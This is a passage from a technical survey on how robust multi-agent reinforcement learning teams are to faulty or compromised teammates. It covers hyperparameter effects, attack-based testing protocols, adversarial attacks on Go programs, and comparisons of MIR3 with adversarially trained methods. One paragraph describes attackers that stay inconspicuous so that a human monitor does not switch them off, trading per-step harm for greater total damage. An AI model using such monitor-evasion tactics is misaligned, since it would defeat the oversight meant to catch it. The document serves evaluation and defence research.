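Teams that performed best without disturbances also tended to be the most robust to mild ones, but this connection weakened as disturbances did more damage. The correlation between undisturbed performance and robustness varied closely with disturbance severity (r = 0.85), and the correlation between undisturbed performance and resilience varied with it somewhat less closely (r = 0.76).

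Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a very mild disturbance barely changes what happens, so the disturbed and undisturbed scores measure almost the same thing. Still, developers can mostly aim for good ordinary performance if they expect small sensor errors, but not if they expect a teammate to fail. Changes to the environment were a partial exception, since undisturbed performance correlated above 0.88 with robustness to them and above 0.95 with resilience. For action disturbances, the trend with severity was not statistically significant (r = 0.37) until the researchers excluded MADDPG, which raised r to 0.69. This result is tentative because they excluded MADDPG after seeing that it did not fit.

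MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to disturbed observations. The study attributes MADDPG's advantage to exploration noise, which continues throughout its training, whereas the other two algorithms become more deterministic as they train. This explanation is plausible, but adding more noise to MADDPG had mixed effects. The study also attributes MAPPO and HAPPO's advantage to their centralised critic, but that cannot be the whole explanation because MADDPG has one too.

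Robustness to one disturbance poorly predicted robustness to another. Li, Mao and colleagues grouped disturbances by whether they affected observations, actions or the environment, and found that correlations between scores were significantly lower for pairs of disturbances from different groups than for pairs from the same group. They describe the groups as uncorrelated, but their tests show only that the correlations differ. Effect sizes calculated from the test statistics show that the kind of disturbance explains about 11% of the variation in the correlations for robustness and 16% for resilience. Whether the disturbance affects one agent or all of them explains only 3% and 5%.

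Even these figures need caution, because the tests imply samples of 156 and 144, while thirteen disturbances form only 78 distinct pairs. The researchers probably counted some pairs twice. They also cite EIR-MAPPO as robust to harmful actions but not to noisy observations, although the paper that introduced it reports that it withstood such noise.

### Which settings helped and which hurt

The study's clearest results concern seven settings. Early stopping here means keeping the best version of a team saved during training instead of the last one. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) estimates how much better an action was than expected, and PopArt rescales the critic's targets as returns grow or shrink. Leaky ReLU is an activation function, the rule that turns a network unit's input into its output.

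The last column shows each t statistic divided by the square root of the number of pairs, which gives the average change in units of the standard deviation of the changes.

| Setting | Effect | t | Pairs | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic learns faster than actor | Helped | 10.02 | 162 | 0.79 |
| GAE | Hurt | 7.44 | 108 | 0.72 |
| More exploration (MAPPO, HAPPO) | Helped | 6.64 | 108 | 0.64 |
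| Parameter sharing | Hurt | 7.01 | 162 | 0.55 |
| Leaky ReLU instead of ReLU | Helped | 6.31 | 162 | 0.50 |
| Early stopping | Helped | 6.16 | 162 | 0.48 |
| PopArt | Hurt | 4.84 | 108 | 0.47 |

162 equals 18 tasks times three algorithms times three measures (undisturbed performance, robustness and resilience). If the researchers formed the pairs this way, a setting could score well mainly because it improves ordinary learning. The three measures also come from the same trained teams, so the pairs are not independent and the t values overstate the certainty. The figure for parameter sharing is also puzzling, because HAPPO does not support sharing and should have contributed no pairs. Network size, discount factor, initialisation and memory had no consistent effect across tasks.

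Some of this advice changes when settings are combined. Li, Mao and colleagues fitted a regression that uses each setting's separate gain to predict the gain from the best combination in each task. A weight of 1 means a setting's separate gain carried over in full, while a negative weight means a larger separate gain was associated with a smaller combined gain. The faster critic had a weight of 0.78 and turning PopArt off had 2.05, which supports both recommendations. But Leaky ReLU had −0.24 and turning GAE off had −0.57. Parameter sharing had a weight of 0.89, which the researchers attribute to the traffic tasks, where the agents are alike. The individual weights are hard to interpret because the regression includes 27 settings, but they give little reason to adopt the whole list together.

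The results also depend on the task. When the researchers trained MAPPO on standard benchmarks, turning parameter sharing off cut the reward on one StarCraft map from 18.6 to 11.6, but raised it by 41% and 47% in two tasks where agents control the joints of a simulated robot. The advice against sharing may therefore not suit StarCraft. Turning GAE off lowered the reward in the two robot tasks by 33% and 66%.

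### Possible mechanisms

Making the critic learn faster than the actor has the most theoretical support. The actor relies on the critic's estimates of the current policy's value, but that policy keeps changing. A faster critic can nearly catch up before the policy changes again, and existing convergence proofs for actor-critic methods rely on this difference in speed. The experiments show that the setting raises scores, but not that more accurate estimates are the reason or that the benefit is specific to disturbances.

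GAE may do harm because it depends on the critic at every step. It calculates the advantage of an action as

Â_t = Σ_l (γλ)^l δ_{t+l}, with δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where V is the critic's estimate and λ is a parameter between 0 and 1. If λ = 1, all the critic's estimates between the first step and the last cancel out, leaving the rewards themselves. With the study's values, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a surprise 20 steps later has a weight of 0.29 instead of 0.82. The action then gets credit for a late reward mainly through the critic's intermediate estimates, and if these are wrong, so is the credit. Li, Mao and colleagues suggest that sparse and variable rewards make such errors worse. Their evidence is a comparison of reward curves, which are smooth in a simulated-robot benchmark and irregular in the robotic-hand environment. They call this analysis preliminary.

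Their explanation for Leaky ReLU is also a conjecture. An ordinary ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input, so a unit whose input is always negative during training has no effect and learns nothing. If a disturbance pushes its input above zero, the unit passes on a signal through weights that training never adjusted. A leaky unit outputs a small negative number instead of zero, so it keeps learning. The study compares the teams' scores, which cannot show whether such units caused the failures.

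Some independent evidence on parameter sharing comes from *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023), which compared robots that shared a network with robots that each had their own, in simulation and on real hardware. Robots with a shared network can still play different roles if the network's input distinguishes one robot from another. Bettini and colleagues found this arrangement brittle, and separate networks were more robust to noise in both training and deployment. One possible reason is that noise in a robot's observation can make a shared network select the wrong role, a mistake that a separate network cannot make in the same way.

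Separate networks may also help a team retain a response it has learned. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) describes two linked robots of different sizes that had to pass through two gaps. During training, one gap became too narrow for the larger robot. When the same disturbance returned later, robots with separate policies were unaffected, while robots with a shared policy did as badly as before. Both teams had already trained with the narrow gap, so this is evidence about memory for a familiar disturbance.

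### The entropy coefficient and unfamiliar partners

One ordinary training setting can determine whether agents can work with partners they haven't trained with. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) varied the coefficient of the entropy bonus for agents playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards but their own. After training, the agents always took their most probable action instead of sampling one.

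With two players, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 barely changed the score with familiar partners, from 24.51 to 24.48, but raised the score in cross-play between separately trained agents from 15.45 to 24.45. A developer who looked only at scores with familiar partners would have chosen 0.01, the worse setting for cross-play. With three players, the cross-play score rose from 3.57 to 24.28.

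A small game in which two agents each choose from three actions illustrates the effect. They earn 2 if both choose the first or both the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. Ordinary training settles on the first or second action, so separately trained agents often mismatch and earn −2 when paired. If strong entropy regularisation keeps the partner nearly random, the first two actions are each worth (2 − 2 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.33 and the third is worth 1, so every agent learns to prefer the third. Forkel and colleagues prove that when the entropy coefficient is above some finite value, exact training of a policy stored as a table leads to the same joint policy from any starting point.

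The same pressure could protect a team from a faulty member. In the crate game, Solo is slightly better than Cooperate with a completely random teammate, so agents trained with an entropy coefficient above about 9.25 would learn to prefer it. They would then earn 4 less per round whenever the teammate works properly. Forkel and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in Yokai, another cooperative game, where separately trained agents became compatible only when the coefficient was too high for effective learning. They did not test faulty teammates.

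Other settings may matter less once the algorithm discourages arbitrary conventions. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested Other-Play, which trains agents with partners whose equivalent actions have been randomly relabelled. They built 22 versions in Yokai with different learning-rate schedules, discount factors, network designs and other details, then discarded 11 that scored badly even with familiar partners. Among the remaining versions, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, well within the margin of error. The settings therefore strongly affected whether agents learned the game, but had little effect on whether competent agents were compatible.

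### Tuning gains and perturbations in model selection

Choosing the best settings for each task improved undisturbed performance by 52.6% on average, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. Li, Mao and colleagues then applied the settings they had selected for plain algorithms to ERNIE, the hybrid method that penalises sensitive policies. These settings improved ERNIE's undisturbed performance by 89.4%, robustness by 65.8% and resilience by 83.0% over its default settings. Hyperparameters had a stronger effect than the choice between the three algorithms in nine of the 18 tasks.

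These averages are probably optimistic, because the researchers selected settings by the same combined score they used to report the gains. If 34 settings are equally good and random error in their scores has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best will appear about 10 points better than average. Evaluating the chosen setting on new training runs removes this bias. Forkel and colleagues did this in Hanabi after choosing their coefficient.

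The agents trained in undisturbed environments, but the researchers chose the training settings partly by how well the resulting teams performed under attack. Early stopping also used results under attack, because it kept the saved version with the highest sum of undisturbed performance, robustness and resilience. It improved these by 2.9%, 13.6% and 2.5%, respectively. Ordinary early stopping, which is based only on undisturbed reward, might not improve robustness as much.

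The study is therefore good evidence that a team can become more robust without training on attacks, but weaker evidence that developers can do without attacks entirely. A developer who adopts a faster critic as a fixed default needs no attacker, but one who repeats the full procedure for a new task would need to know which disturbances to expect and run them against every candidate version. Four of the 13 disturbances use a learned attacker, so testing 34 versions could mean training 136 attackers for each algorithm and random seed. Selecting versions with one group of disturbances and testing them with another would at least show whether the gains extend beyond the disturbances used for selection.

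Unequal tuning can also distort comparisons between methods. Suppose an untrained team scores 0 under attack and a plain algorithm with default settings scores 50. Tuning with an average gain would raise the plain algorithm's score to about 67. A new method that scores 65 after tuning would look 30% better than the default baseline, although the tuned baseline beats it. Comparing methods at default settings might instead underrate ERNIE, which gained even more from new settings than the plain algorithms did. The percentage gains for ERNIE and the plain algorithms start from different baselines, so they do not show which is more robust after tuning. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of tuning trials and select their settings by the same score.

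## How robustness is tested

A policy trained without attackers still has to be tested against them, because undisturbed episodes contain none of the behaviour the team is supposed to withstand. The result depends on how strong the attackers are, so a fragile team can look robust if it is tested only against weak ones.

### Attacking a frozen team

The MIR3 experiments in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* follow a protocol that suits any training method. With restarts and fresh episodes added, it has six steps:

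1. Train the team several times from different random seeds, then freeze every policy.
2. Choose which agents are compromised.
3. Put a new attacker in their place and train it to minimise the team's reward until it stops improving. Repeat this from several starting points.
4. Keep the most harmful attacker and score it on new episodes.
5. Repeat for every possible victim and every trained team.
6. Report the nominal score and the score under attack, with intervals.

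The new episodes matter because choosing the lowest of several noisy scores makes an attack look more harmful than it is. Li and colleagues used five seeds, attacked through each agent in turn and reported 95% confidence intervals. With ten robots, five seeds require training 50 attackers per method, even if the method uses no attackers in its own training.

Freezing the team turns the attack into an ordinary learning problem. Let v be the compromised agent, and let x contain the state of the environment and the other agents' histories. If the attacker takes action a_v, its expected reward is

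r_v(x, a_v) = − Σ π_−v(**a**_−v | **h**_−v) R(s, a_v, **a**_−v),

where the sum is over the other agents' joint actions. The same averaging gives the probabilities of the next x. Since π_−v is fixed, neither changes while the attacker learns. In the one-step crate game, for example, the attacker only has to discover that idling costs the team most when the sound robot sometimes cooperates.

Attackers do not see all of x, so a single attacker faces a partially observable problem. Several attackers face a Dec-POMDP and have to learn to coordinate, which probably makes their most harmful behaviour harder to find.

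### When a weak attacker makes a team look robust

Every team with fixed policies has a worst-case attacker. Li and colleagues state that their attackers always follow the optimal worst-case policy, but training a neural network cannot guarantee finding it. A trained attacker therefore gives only an upper limit on the team's worst-case reward. If the attacker cuts the reward to 3, the true worst case is 3 or lower. If the reward stays at 9, the team may be robust, or training may have missed a more damaging attack.

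In the repeated crate game, for example, the agent that adapts to its teammate earns 5.94 per round over 100 rounds with a teammate that always idles, almost as much as an agent that always plays Solo. Only an attacker that learns to alternate between cooperating and idling reveals that the adaptive agent's reward can fall to 3.

Results from Kazari and Dán show that the problem also arises in practice. On 2s3z, BATPAL won 72% of games against ACT, their reward-minimising attacker, but only 38% against an attacker trained against EIR-MAPPO, so 72% cannot be its worst case. Attackers borrowed from other policies are therefore a useful check. If one does more harm than a newly trained attacker, the new one needs more training or a different starting point.

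### Evidence from superhuman Go programs

Some of the most thorough tests of this kind come from the board game Go, although its players are opponents, not teammates. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play and combines a neural network with search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers that won over 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Training the attackers took less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. They lose to amateur players. In the best-known attack, KataGo forms a ring-shaped group of stones and wrongly treats the group as safe until the attacker can capture it.

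A policy that becomes highly skilled through self-play is therefore not necessarily robust, even if every training opponent tries to win. A cooperative team in nominal training faces no such opponents, so a high nominal score is even weaker evidence of robustness.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against new attackers. The results depend on the amount of search, measured in visits per move. They estimate that 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

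- KataGo's developer had added positions based on the ring attack to a small share of its training games. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. After further training against this program, however, the attacker won 92% of games, using 8% as much compute as the defence.
- The researchers also alternated between training the program and training the attacker for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The last attacker in the series, which had used 26% of the program's compute, still won 42% at 65,536 visits.
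- Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different network design, did not remove the weakness. The new program lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker at 512 visits, and 78% at 65,536 visits to an attacker trained further against it.

The defences increased the resources needed for an attack, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Three intermediate programs from the nine rounds had looked robust because the attackers trained against them won relatively few games. The final attacker beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in local minima.

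An attacker's starting point also affected which weakness it exploited. Most of the successful attackers used variants of the ring attack, but one that began from an early version of the original attacker exploited an unrelated weakness, in which the program needlessly gave away two stones. That attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness partly by the compute needed to train a successful attacker. A graph of the team's score against the attacker's training compute would show this and whether the attacker was still improving when training stopped.

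The Go results do not predict how much a compromised teammate would hurt a cooperative team. The Go attackers could query the program's network while planning their moves, whereas a compromised robot usually cannot query its teammates' networks. On the other hand, a Go program can beat these attackers by playing correctly, while a team with a saboteur may have no good response.

### Transferred and inconspicuous attacks

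Transferred attacks need little compute because one attacker can test many teams without further training. An attack that works reveals a real weakness, but a failed attack is little evidence that a team is robust. The Go attacker, for example, at first won no games but later won 92%.

Attacks described as unseen may still resemble those from training. Lee and colleagues tested teams against attacks generated from random seeds not used in training. This shows whether a team has only memorised particular attackers, but attackers produced by the same method may behave alike. Their tests also include several other kinds of attack, which provide stronger evidence of generalisation.

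Other attackers do less harm at each step so that they look normal. This matters when an operator monitors the robots and can switch off a suspicious one. Suppose an obvious attacker lowers the team's reward by 10 per step until a monitor removes it after five steps, while an inconspicuous one lowers it by 1 per step for 150 steps. The second does three times as much damage in total.

Kazari and Dán trained two attackers, DYN-1 and DYN-2, to do harm while behaving normally, with more weight on normal behaviour in DYN-2. ACT pursued harm alone. On 2s3z, ordinary MAPPO won 0% of games against ACT, 10% against DYN-1 and 38% against DYN-2, as one would expect if attackers give up some harm to look normal. BATPAL won 72%, 52% and 71% respectively, so DYN-1 hurt it more than ACT did.

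The partial control that Liu and colleagues studied also limits how conspicuous an attack is. They prove that when an attacker has control probability ε, the changes in how often the game visits each state add up to at most 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this bound is 198ε. Since the total change can never exceed 2, the bound is only useful if ε is below about 1%. In a simulated sumo contest, their attackers still looked much more normal than unconstrained ones with the same win rate.

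### Random faults, stronger opponents and unfamiliar partners

Tests with random faults estimate how a team copes with ordinary breakdowns. Li and colleagues added random noise to every agent's observations, and in another test made each agent repeat its previous action with 30% probability at each step. Lee and colleagues disabled one or two units, or reduced the team's initial health by 10% to 20%.

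These tests are useful if the faults resemble those expected in operation, but they can miss rare disasters. If a fault ruins 1% of episodes, a test of 50 episodes has a 61% chance of including none of them. Some faults also have little effect on a particular task. For example, repeating an action is harmless when the agent would have chosen it again.

Li and colleagues also raised the built-in StarCraft opponent from level 7 to level 9. This tests whether a team can handle a harder environment when all its members work properly. Cross-play tests how well agents work with unfamiliar partners, but it does not cover sabotage, since those partners are normally trying to help.

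### Hand-written behavioural tests

Average reward can also hide whether an agent responds sensibly in a particular situation. To check this, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where programmers specify difficult inputs and the correct outputs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, they placed agents in Overcooked situations where the right behaviour was obvious to a person, ran each situation 50 times and counted how often the agent succeeded.

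Some tests concern unusual states, such as a finished soup left on a counter, which the agent should deliver. Others concern the partner's behavior. For example, the agent should step aside if a partner carrying soup refuses to give way. Memory tests require the agent to notice that its partner has stopped moving, then take over the partner's work.

None of the trained agents scored above 65%. A hand-written planning program scored 86% on the tests of unusual states, 95% on those with different partners and 75% on those meant to require memory, so higher scores were possible. The program had almost no memory, so the memory tests do not measure memory alone.

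Knott and colleagues also measured each agent's average reward with 20 new partners, half of them models of human play and half planning programs. When training episodes began from situations recorded in human games, scores on the behavioural tests generally rose, but reward with these partners stayed the same or fell. A developer who looked only at that reward would have had no reason to adopt the change.

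Behavioural tests can show exactly what an agent does wrong, but they cover only the situations their designers thought of. Knott and colleagues also left out situations where the right response was ambiguous, and they note that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust.

### How measures can disagree

The choice of measure can determine which team appears more robust. In Kazari and Dán's foraging task, ACT cut BATPAL's normalised score from 1.00 to 0.35 and EIR-MAPPO's from 0.59 to 0.15. BATPAL lost more points but still finished with the higher score. A defender that knew the attacker scored 0.50.

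| Measure | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score under attack | 0.35 | 0.15 | BATPAL |
| Drop from nominal score | 0.65 | 0.44 | EIR-MAPPO |
| Share of normalised score kept | 35% | 25% | BATPAL |
| Share of raw reward kept | 70% | 75% | EIR-MAPPO |
| Regret against the informed defender | 0.15 | 0.35 | BATPAL |

EIR-MAPPO has the smaller drop because it earns less before the attack, and a team that scored 0 even without an attack would have no drop at all. Percentage drops also depend on where the scale begins. Raw rewards in this task run from 0.40 to 0.74, so the figures for raw reward assume that a normalised score of 0 means 0.40. BATPAL is the better choice of the two because it earns more both with and without the attack.

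Regret is how far a policy's score under attack falls short of what an informed defender achieved. For any single attack, regret and the score under attack always rank policies in the same order, but the rankings can differ when researchers take the worst result over several attacks. Over the ten attacks in the foraging task, RAP did better on lowest score (0.15 against 0.03 for Gen-Maxmin), but Gen-Maxmin did better on largest regret (0.44 against 0.59 for RAP).

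### Problems with the benchmarks

Some tasks become impossible when an attacker controls one agent. Knott and colleagues point out that in Overcooked, an attacker could stand at the delivery point, and no policy would then earn any reward. Li and colleagues found their StarCraft tasks unsolvable with one compromised unit, so they gave the team extra units. Against three enemies, for example, the team has four units when one is compromised and five when two are.

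The extra units make the test informative, but they also change the task. When nobody attacks, the team outnumbers its enemies, which may hide a loss of ordinary performance. The results come from teams with spare members, which many real teams don't have. Papers also become harder to compare, because Kazari and Dán used 2s3z with its usual five units, while Li and colleagues used a version with six.

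An informed defender can help show whether a task is still solvable. If it wins often against a particular attacker, a good response to that attacker exists, though the attacker might adapt. Without an informed defender, a score of zero for every method could mean either that the task is impossible or that all the methods are poor.

The main argument for training without perturbations is that large teams have too many threat scenarios for adversarial training to cover. Most of the test teams are small, so they hardly test this argument. When exactly one unit is compromised, a team of four has only four scenarios, few enough for adversarial training to practise each one many times, and even a team of ten robots has only ten.

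When more than one agent was compromised, Li and colleagues sampled five scenarios at random. A team of five has ten possible pairs of attackers, so five different pairs would include the most damaging pair half the time. In a team of ten, the chance would be 11%.

Averaging a team's scores over which agent is compromised can hide a single point of failure. Suppose one four-agent team scores 18, 18, 18 and 2, depending on which agent is compromised, and another scores 13 every time. The first team has the higher average, 14, but it nearly fails when one particular agent is compromised.

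Results from only a few seeds are uncertain, and attacking each team several times does not fully solve this. If Li and colleagues attack five trained four-agent teams through each member, they get 20 results, but these are not independent trials of the training method. If the scores differed only between teams, a confidence interval calculated as if all 20 were independent would be about a third as wide as it should be.

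Differences that look large can therefore be due to chance. On one map, Lee and colleagues found that hiding observations gave an average win rate 17 points higher than adding noise, but the standard deviations were 7.2 and 22.1 points. If each average comes from five runs, as in their main comparison, the 95% interval for the difference is about −10 to 44 points.

### What a robustness claim should report

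A claim that a team is robust to its members' behaviour should report at least the following:

- which agents may be compromised, how many at once and for how long, and what the attacker can observe and control
- nominal scores and scores under attack in the task's own units, including the score for the worst victim as well as the average
- the number of independently trained teams, with intervals that treat each team as one result
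- whether the attackers trained against the final frozen team, from how many starting points and with how much compute, and whether more training still lowered the team's score
- scores for the ordinary backbone and an informed defender under the same conditions
- any extra agents or other changes to the task, and any attacks that the researchers used to choose training settings

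## Measured comparisons of training with and without perturbations

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* provides the most direct comparison. Li and colleagues trained their own method, MIR3, without attackers and trained several competing methods with simulated attacks. They then froze the teams' policies and trained new attackers against them. The tests covered StarCraft battles, simulated drones and small wheeled robots.

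### MIR3 in simulation

| Simulated task | Backbone | Robust methods compared with MIR3 | Compromised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six StarCraft maps | MADDPG | M3DDPG, ROMAX, ERNIE, ROM-Q | One or two |
| Six StarCraft maps | QMIX | ERNIE, ROM-Q | One or two |
| Two quadrotor tasks | MAPPO | ERNIE, ROM-Q, EIR-MAPPO | One or two |
| Rendezvous with ten robots | MADDPG | M3DDPG, ROMAX, ERNIE, ROM-Q | One |

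MIR3 was the most robust method on all six StarCraft maps with both backbones, whether the attackers controlled one unit or two. It also did best in the simulated rendezvous task. With the quadrotors (small four-rotor drones), EIR-MAPPO did well under attack, but MIR3 did better. Li and colleagues report that MIR3 did not reduce performance in any of these tasks when there was no attack.

Each result with one compromised agent combines five random seeds with every choice of victim. The consistent results across maps and backbones are good evidence that MIR3 beat these versions of the other methods. It is less clear how far the result extends to other tasks, since the six maps come from one game and share most of its rules.

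Recorded games suggest how the teams differed. With four units against three, attackers rarely drew the adversarially trained MADDPG teams out of position, but those teams, unlike the MIR3 team, no longer concentrated their fire on one enemy. With QMIX, the attacker made the units of all the teams except MIR3's move back and forth without attacking, and it affected the MIR3 units less.

The advantage was less secure in a larger battle of nine units against eight, where the preprint reports that all methods did worse. MIR3 units trained with MADDPG sometimes attacked different enemies, and those trained with QMIX still wavered, although they won the recorded game. This weakness matters more than it would on a small map, because large teams are the main reason to train without attackers.

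MIR3 also performed best under random faults, which Li and colleagues tested only with MADDPG, on two maps. The faults were noisy observations, repeated actions and stronger enemies. Adversarial training improved only slightly on plain MADDPG in these tests. Li and colleagues think this is because it prepares a team for the perturbations defined in training and generalises poorly to ordinary faults.

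### How strong the adversarial baselines were

Some of the adversarial methods trained against very small perturbations. M3DDPG was designed for continuous actions, so Li and colleagues adapted it to StarCraft by shifting the action probabilities that the critic receives. They shifted them by only 0.003, whereas a compromised unit can stop attacking, which changes a probability from 1 to 0. They explain that larger shifts prevented the team from learning to cooperate, and that they chose the largest value that still improved robustness.

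ROMAX was also mild, giving its pessimistic estimate a weight of only 0.1 in StarCraft and 0.01 in rendezvous. If the ordinary estimate is 10 and the pessimistic one is 0, the actor in rendezvous trains on a value of 9.9. ERNIE took one gradient step to find its perturbation and limited it to 0.1 in both StarCraft and rendezvous. By contrast, λ, the weight of MIR3's penalty, varied tenfold between tasks and backbones.

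All the methods used the same network design and general training settings. No method could therefore win because it had a larger network, but the settings may have suited some methods better than others. Li, Mao and colleagues found in their hyperparameter study that better settings can make ERNIE much more robust.

Li and colleagues also found that the adversarially trained teams did well against the attackers from training but badly against new ones, which supports the explanation that the training attacks were too weak or too inaccurate. But this finding covers only the methods tested. Li and colleagues cite ROMANCE, which trains against a varied population of attackers, but did not test it, and BATPAL and IBAL appeared later.

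In the preprint, Li and colleagues concede that max-min training against worst-case attackers may work better than MIR3 when a task has only one or very few threat scenarios. The conclusion of the journal version omits this limitation. If the concession is right, the map with four units against three should favour max-min training, because it has one compromised unit and only four scenarios. MIR3 still outperformed the adversarial baselines there. Either the concession is too cautious or those baselines fell well short of what max-min training could achieve.

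### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Li and colleagues varied λ on the map with four units against three, using MADDPG. With λ = 0, MIR3 is identical to plain MADDPG. Values up to 5 × 10⁻⁴ made the team more robust and slightly improved its ordinary performance. Above 5 × 10⁻⁴, performance collapsed with and without an attack.

The λ chosen for StarCraft with MADDPG, 5 × 10⁻⁴, is therefore the largest value that worked on this map. Choosing λ and testing the method on the same map can make the result look better than it would elsewhere. This matters less on the other five maps, because the preprint lists one λ per backbone for all StarCraft maps.

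Performance without perturbations collapsed together with robustness, so a developer might be able to choose λ without an attacker by raising it until unperturbed reward falls and then lowering it again. Li and colleagues did not test this procedure, and it would fail on a task where robustness falls before unperturbed reward does.

### Training time

On small maps, training MIR3 takes only slightly longer than ordinary training. The preprint gives the following times in seconds per epoch, averaged over 50 episodes on one graphics card. The StarCraft figures are for four units against three.

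| Method | StarCraft, MADDPG | StarCraft, QMIX | Rendezvous, MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain backbone | 0.28 ± 0.11 | 0.69 ± 0.17 | 0.61 ± 0.04 |
| MIR3 | 0.31 ± 0.16 | 0.81 ± 0.09 | 0.63 ± 0.04 |
| ERNIE | 0.40 ± 0.14 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.57 ± 0.12 |
| M3DDPG | 0.41 ± 0.12 | – | 2.16 ± 0.29 |
| ROM-Q | 0.42 ± 0.15 | 1.01 ± 0.08 | 2.43 ± 0.29 |
| ROMAX | 0.48 ± 0.14 | – | 2.82 ± 0.40 |

Li and colleagues say that methods which consider threats take 29.03% longer than MIR3 in StarCraft with MADDPG. This figure compares MIR3 with ERNIE, the fastest of those methods: (0.40 − 0.31)/0.31 = 29%. Equivalently, MIR3 takes 22.5% less time than ERNIE (0.09/0.40). It takes 35% less time than ROMAX, the slowest method.

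The margins in the MADDPG column are wide. If they are standard deviations over the 50 episodes, the gap between MIR3 and ERNIE is about three standard errors and probably real, but the gap between MIR3 and plain MADDPG is only about one standard error. In rendezvous, the differences between MIR3 and the adversarial methods are far larger than the margins.

The journal version adds two more maps. The next table shows times relative to the plain backbone's, which is set to 1. The other times are calculated from the published percentages, assuming that these are again relative to the fastest competing method.

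| Task | Backbone | MIR3 | Cheapest competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units against 3 | MADDPG | 1.11 | 1.43 |
| 4 units against 3 | QMIX | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 6 units of two types against 5 | MADDPG | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| 9 units against 8 | MADDPG | 1.55 | 2.70 |
| Rendezvous with 10 robots | MADDPG | 1.03 | 2.57 |

(The journal version prints the nine-unit map's name twice in its list of these percentages. The order of the list suggests that the second entry, 26.58%, belongs to the six-unit map.)

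MIR3's overhead reached 55% in the task with nine units against eight. The number of agents cannot be the only reason, because the overhead was 3% with ten robots. MIR3 still had its largest time savings in these two tasks, which fits the argument that attacks become time-consuming as teams grow.

Time per epoch leaves out the time spent choosing settings. With MADDPG and four units against three, training MIR3 with two values of λ takes a total of 0.62 seconds per epoch, longer than one run of any competing method. In rendezvous, two MIR3 runs take a total of 1.26 seconds per epoch, less than one run of ERNIE. The other methods need tuning too, so a fair comparison would count every trial and measure how long each method takes to reach a given level of robustness.

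### Ten real robots

Li and colleagues then copied the rendezvous policies from simulation to ten small wheeled e-puck2 robots, one of which followed the attacker's policy. Over ten runs of each method, MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than that of the best competing method.

The plain MADDPG robots failed to gather. The adversarially trained teams did much better, but the attacker still misled at least one robot in each team. The MIR3 robots gathered without being drawn away. They had chased the attacker in simulation but did not do so in the real arena, so chasing cannot explain their advantage there.

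This is useful evidence that MIR3's benefit can survive imperfect sensors and motors, but it covers only one task and one kind of robot. The attacker was also trained in simulation, and one trained on the real robots might have done more harm. Unless the ten runs included several separately trained teams, they show how much the result varied between runs but not how much retraining MIR3 would change it.

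The 14.29% figure also depends on where the reward scale begins. An increase from 70 to 80 is 14.29%, but if every score were 100 points higher, the same 10-point increase would be 5.9%.

The journal version added EIR-MAPPO to the real-robot comparison but reported the same 14.29% as the preprint, so EIR-MAPPO apparently did not beat the previous best method. Li and colleagues say they tested EIR-MAPPO only with MAPPO because it needs stochastic policies. It therefore probably differed from the other robot teams in both its backbone and its defence.

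### Tests by the developers of IBAL

Lee and colleagues cite MIR3 as an example of regularisation but leave it out of their comparison. The nine methods they compare all use QMIX, which MIR3 also supports. They trained each one for ten million steps, starting from a QMIX network already trained for one million. Li and colleagues trained their QMIX teams for four million steps in total, so even plain QMIX may behave differently in the two papers.

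IBAL, which hides teammates from one another and disrupts their actions during training, did better than plain QMIX and the other robust methods under a range of attacks. It also had a clear advantage when one or two units were missing. Most other teams did much worse in that test, including several trained against attackers.

One experiment with IBAL isolates the effect of perturbations better than a comparison between different algorithms. It varied the maximum number of units that IBAL could place in the smaller group it attacks. With a limit of zero there is no attack, and performance matched that of plain QMIX. When one unit was missing at test time, robustness generally rose with the limit, up to a point. A limit of one worked best on the five-unit map 2s3z, while results on an eight-unit map were stable up to a limit of four.

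On the eight-unit map, removing either the observation attack or the action attack substantially lowered the win rate when a unit was missing. Hiding random parts of the observations also helped, but less than IBAL's targeted choice. Perturbations therefore improved robustness here, but the test fault closely resembles the training, because a unit that cannot see a teammate is in much the same position as one whose teammate is missing.

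IBAL also did better than the other methods when there was no attack on the team in SMACv2, a more random version of the StarCraft benchmark, so training with perturbations does not always make a team worse at its ordinary task.

### Plain MAPPO against adversarially trained teams

Kazari and Dán compared plain MAPPO with four adversarial training methods in four tasks: foraging with five agents, the navigation task Spread with three agents, and the StarCraft maps 2s3z, with five units, and MMM, with ten. They did not test MIR3 either.

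In the table, level 1 is the mildest range of attacks and level 4 the most severe. "Unseen" is the average over three attacks that no team faced in training. The informed defender knows the attacker's type. Scores are win rates in StarCraft and normalised rewards in the other two tasks.

| Task and attack | Plain MAPPO | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | BATPAL | Informed defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
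| Foraging, none | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
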